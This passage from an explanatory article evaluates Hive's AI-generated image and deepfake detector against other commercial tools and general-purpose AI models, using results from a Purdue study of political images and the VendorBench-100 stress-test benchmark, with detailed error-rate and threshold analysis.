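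Ten hired annotators labelled each image by eye, without searching online. Specialists in political deepfakes then used fact-checking sites and their knowledge of events to review every image that fewer than eight annotators had called fake or that any annotator had called real. The team left out images it could not label confidently, which may have removed some of the hardest cases.

The researchers ran Hive on 16 September 2025. The table compares it with some of the other commercial detectors and with three general-purpose AI models.

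| Detector or model | Accuracy | Miss rate | Real images flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality Defender | 93.51% | 5.53% | 4 | 0.958 |
| Is It AI | 89.61% | 12.00% | 0 | 0.962 |
| AI or Not | 89.22% | 12.00% | 1 | 0.950 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.79% | 6.50% | 13 | 0.655 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.50% | 14.00% | 1 | 0.930 |
| Calling every image fake | 86.21% | 0% | 32 | 0.500 |
| GPT-5 | 84.55% | 18.00% | 0 | 0.966 |
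| Hive | 83.62% | 18.50% | 1 | 0.945 |

The numbers of real images flagged as fake are calculated from the published percentages, though GPT-5's percentages fit only approximately. Lin and colleagues describe a set of 214 fake and 18 real images, but their results fit 200 fake and 32 real. One AI model that called every image fake had an accuracy of 86.21%, which is 200 out of 232. Hive's miss rate is exactly 37 out of 200, which no whole number of misses out of 214 would produce. Its accuracy corresponds to 194 correct verdicts and 38 errors, so besides the 37 misses, it flagged one real image as fake.

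The paper calls the miss rate the "false acceptance rate". In one sentence about Hive's video results, the term means the share of real videos flagged as fake, but elsewhere it means the share of fakes that pass as real. The second meaning fits the counts and the zero rate for the model that labeled everything fake.

Hive therefore classified six fewer images correctly than the always-fake baseline. Its verdicts were still far more informative than that rule, which would have flagged all 32 real images. Of the 164 images Hive flagged, 163 were fake. Its "real" verdicts were much less reliable, because 37 of the 68 images it passed were fake. If only half of the images had been fake, the same error rates would have made about 16% of the passed images fake.

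With samples this small, Hive's true miss rate on similar images could be between about 14% and 25%, and its false alarm rate could be as high as about 16%.

### What the Purdue test counted as fake

The researchers labelled an image fake if someone had significantly altered it, with or without AI, so Photoshop edits, memes and cartoons could all count. Hive's detector looks for AI generation, so a correct low score for a joke made in Photoshop could still be counted as a miss. The paper does not break down Hive's 37 misses by type, so its miss rate on AI-generated images alone could be lower or higher than 18.5%.

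This broad definition suits the researchers' purpose because they wanted to know what would happen if ordinary people relied on these tools to check political images, and a misleading image can do harm whether or not AI made it. For tools that returned both a verdict and a score, as Hive did, they used the company's verdict instead of applying a threshold of 0.5 to the score.

Lin and colleagues warn readers against using the results simply to rank the tools, partly because some labels were matters of judgement. AI or Not missed 13 fewer fakes than Hive, but the gap could be partly due to chance. In the Chicago study of art, Hive had been more accurate than Optic, which runs AI or Not. Chance alone probably does not explain Reality Defender's lead over Hive, but Reality Defender also wrongly flagged four real images, compared with one for Hive. Illuminarty did much worse than the other three,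 with an accuracy of 49.37%.

High accuracy was also misleading for some of the other detectors. Incode, which specialises in identity checks, rejected images without a large enough face and was 91.07% accurate on the rest, but its AUC was 0.527, close to chance. F3Net, an academic detector, was 89.36% accurate, but its published results fit a smaller set of 188 images in which it wrongly flagged all 15 real ones as fake. Hive was much better at ranking fakes above real images than the academic detectors, none of which had an AUC above 0.75.

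### Other tests of public and commercial tools

Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, tested Hive and other commercial services on images that social media users and journalists had suspected of being fake. Their contracts with the companies required them to keep each detector's results anonymous. The best image detector was 82% accurate in the main results and 86% in the supplement. The top three detected 64% to 79% of the fakes, and at least 97% of the images each flagged were fake. Hive is therefore not unusual in missing many fakes while rarely flagging real images.

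Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues (2026) found in *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?* that investigators with law enforcement experience outperformed six public tools, which did not include Hive.

### A benchmark of hard images

For VendorBench-100, Deshmukh and colleagues chose each of the 79 fakes to test a particular weakness. They included:

- face swaps in selfies, where everything outside the face is genuine;
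- stills from AI-generated videos, with black bars and colour grading that make them look like film;
- talking avatars pasted onto a background;
- photographs in which a phone's AI tool had changed a small area;
- heavily compressed frames from older research collections.

The set also had fully AI-generated pictures and fakes from unknown tools. Of the 100 images, 78 were at most 256 pixels on the longer side, which leaves a detector little fine detail to examine. The 21 real images were ordinary selfies, portraits and casual photographs.

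| Detector or model | Accuracy | Fakes caught | Real images flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 96% | 77 of 78 | 3 of 21 | 0.979 |
| Reality Defender | 85% | 66 of 79 | 2 of 21 | 0.890 |
| Gemini | 61% | 41 of 79 | 1 of 21 | 0.700 |
| TruthScan | 49% | 28 of 79 | 0 of 21 | 0.923 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 28 of 79 | 0 of 21 | 0.791 |
| Hive | 45% | 24 of 79 | 0 of 21 | 0.900 |
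| Sightengine | 41% | 20 of 79 | 0 of 21 | 0.702 |
| GPT | 37% | 18 of 79 | 2 of 21 | 0.621 |

Neural Defend returned no verdict on one fake. Hive's accuracy was far below the 79% that labeling every image fake would have achieved, and 72% of the images Hive labeled real were fake.

Because accuracy rewards calling everything fake on such a set, Deshmukh and colleagues ranked the 36 detectors and models by the Matthews correlation coefficient. This measure is 0 for a detector no better than chance and 1 for one that makes no errors. To calculate it, multiply the number of fakes caught by the number of real images passed, then subtract the product of the two kinds of error. Divide the result by the square root of the product of four totals: images flagged, images passed, fakes and real images. For Hive, this gives:

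(24 × 21 − 55 × 0) / √(24 × 76 × 79 × 21) = 0.29

Hive ranked sixth on this measure, third by AUC and 22nd by accuracy. Its rank varied so much because it made only one kind of error, and because its scores distinguished real images from fakes better than its verdicts did.

### What a lower threshold could change

The benchmark's 79 fakes and 21 real images form 1,659 possible pairs of a fake and a real image. An AUC of 0.900 means that the fake scored higher in about 1,493 of them. The 24 fakes that Hive caught scored above the threshold of 0.5 and no real image did, so these fakes scored higher in all 504 of their pairs. The 55 fakes that Hive missed must therefore have scored higher than the real image in about 989 of their 1,155 pairs, or about 86%.

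The published figures do not show exactly where the scores lay, but they do limit what a lower threshold could have gained and cost:

- **No false alarms:** With the threshold just above the highest-scoring real image, Hive would have caught between 24 and 71 fakes. Catching more than 71 would have required a higher AUC. Accuracy would have been between 45% and 92%.
- **Five false alarms:** With the threshold low enough to flag five real images, Hive would have caught at least 52 fakes, assuming no tied scores. Accuracy would have been at least 68%.

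Five false alarms on 21 real images is a rate of 24%. That might be acceptable to an investigator who checks every flag by hand, but not to a website that receives mostly real photographs. Deshmukh and colleagues have released results for each image, which other researchers could use to work out the trade-off between false alarms and missed fakes.

### Was the benchmark fair to Hive?

The benchmark is too small to measure Hive's detection rate precisely. Even if the fakes were a random sample, 24 out of 79 would be compatible with a true rate between about 21% and 41%. In fact the fakes were hand-picked, and some were near-duplicates, so the result is weak evidence of how often Hive misses fakes in ordinary use. Deshmukh and colleagues describe the set as a stress test and do not claim that it measures real-world accuracy.

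They ran each detector once. A second run would probably matter more for the general-purpose AI models, whose answers can vary, than for a classifier like Hive's, which should normally give the same image the same score until the company updates it.

More seriously, the paper does not specify which of Hive's two scores the researchers used. If they used only the AI-generated score, they tested Hive on face swaps without the model it built to detect face swaps.

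Neural Defend had an advantage because its service runs several checks on each image, and the researchers used whichever gave the highest probability that the image was fake. The equivalent for Hive would have been the higher of its AI-generated and deepfake scores. Using that score could only have increased the number of fakes Hive caught, though it might also have added false alarms. The paper gives no results by type of fake, so readers cannot tell how many of Hive's 55 misses were face swaps.

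The choice of score probably does not explain all the misses. The set also included small AI edits, which Hive had often missed in the FragFake study. The low resolution may also have made detection harder, as it apparently did for one image in the 2023 New York Times test.

The six authors list only university and college affiliations. The paper has no statement on funding or competing interests, so readers can't tell from it whether the authors had ties to the companies tested. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, declare public funding and no competing interests. Some companies gave them free access for preliminary tests, but they obtained access independently for the published results.

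### Hive against general-purpose AI models

On the political images, Hive did about as well as GPT-5, missing 37 fakes to GPT-5's 36. Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed nine fewer fakes than Hive and flagged one real image. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 13 of the 32 real images (41%) and was more accurate than the other three only because the set contained few real images.

The general-purpose models may have used information from outside the image. Lin and colleagues suggest that paid models can look up information online, and fact-checkers have already written about many political fakes. A model could recognise a well-known fake this way without finding any trace of AI in the pixels. Lin and colleagues did not test this explanation.

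The results from VendorBench-100 are consistent with this explanation. Most of its images were not famous, and the researchers gave them neutral file names. GPT's AUC was 0.621 on these images, compared with 0.966 on the political ones, while Hive's fell only from 0.945 to 0.900. But the two teams used different prompts and probably different versions of GPT, so other explanations are possible.

Hive's scores separated real from fake VendorBench images better than those of any of the seven general-purpose models, the best of which had an AUC of 0.791. Yet Gemini caught 41 fakes with one false alarm, while Hive caught 24. Someone who accepted each tool's verdict would have done better with Gemini on these images. Hive's scores would have been more useful to someone with enough known real and fake images of the same kind to choose a suitable threshold in advance.
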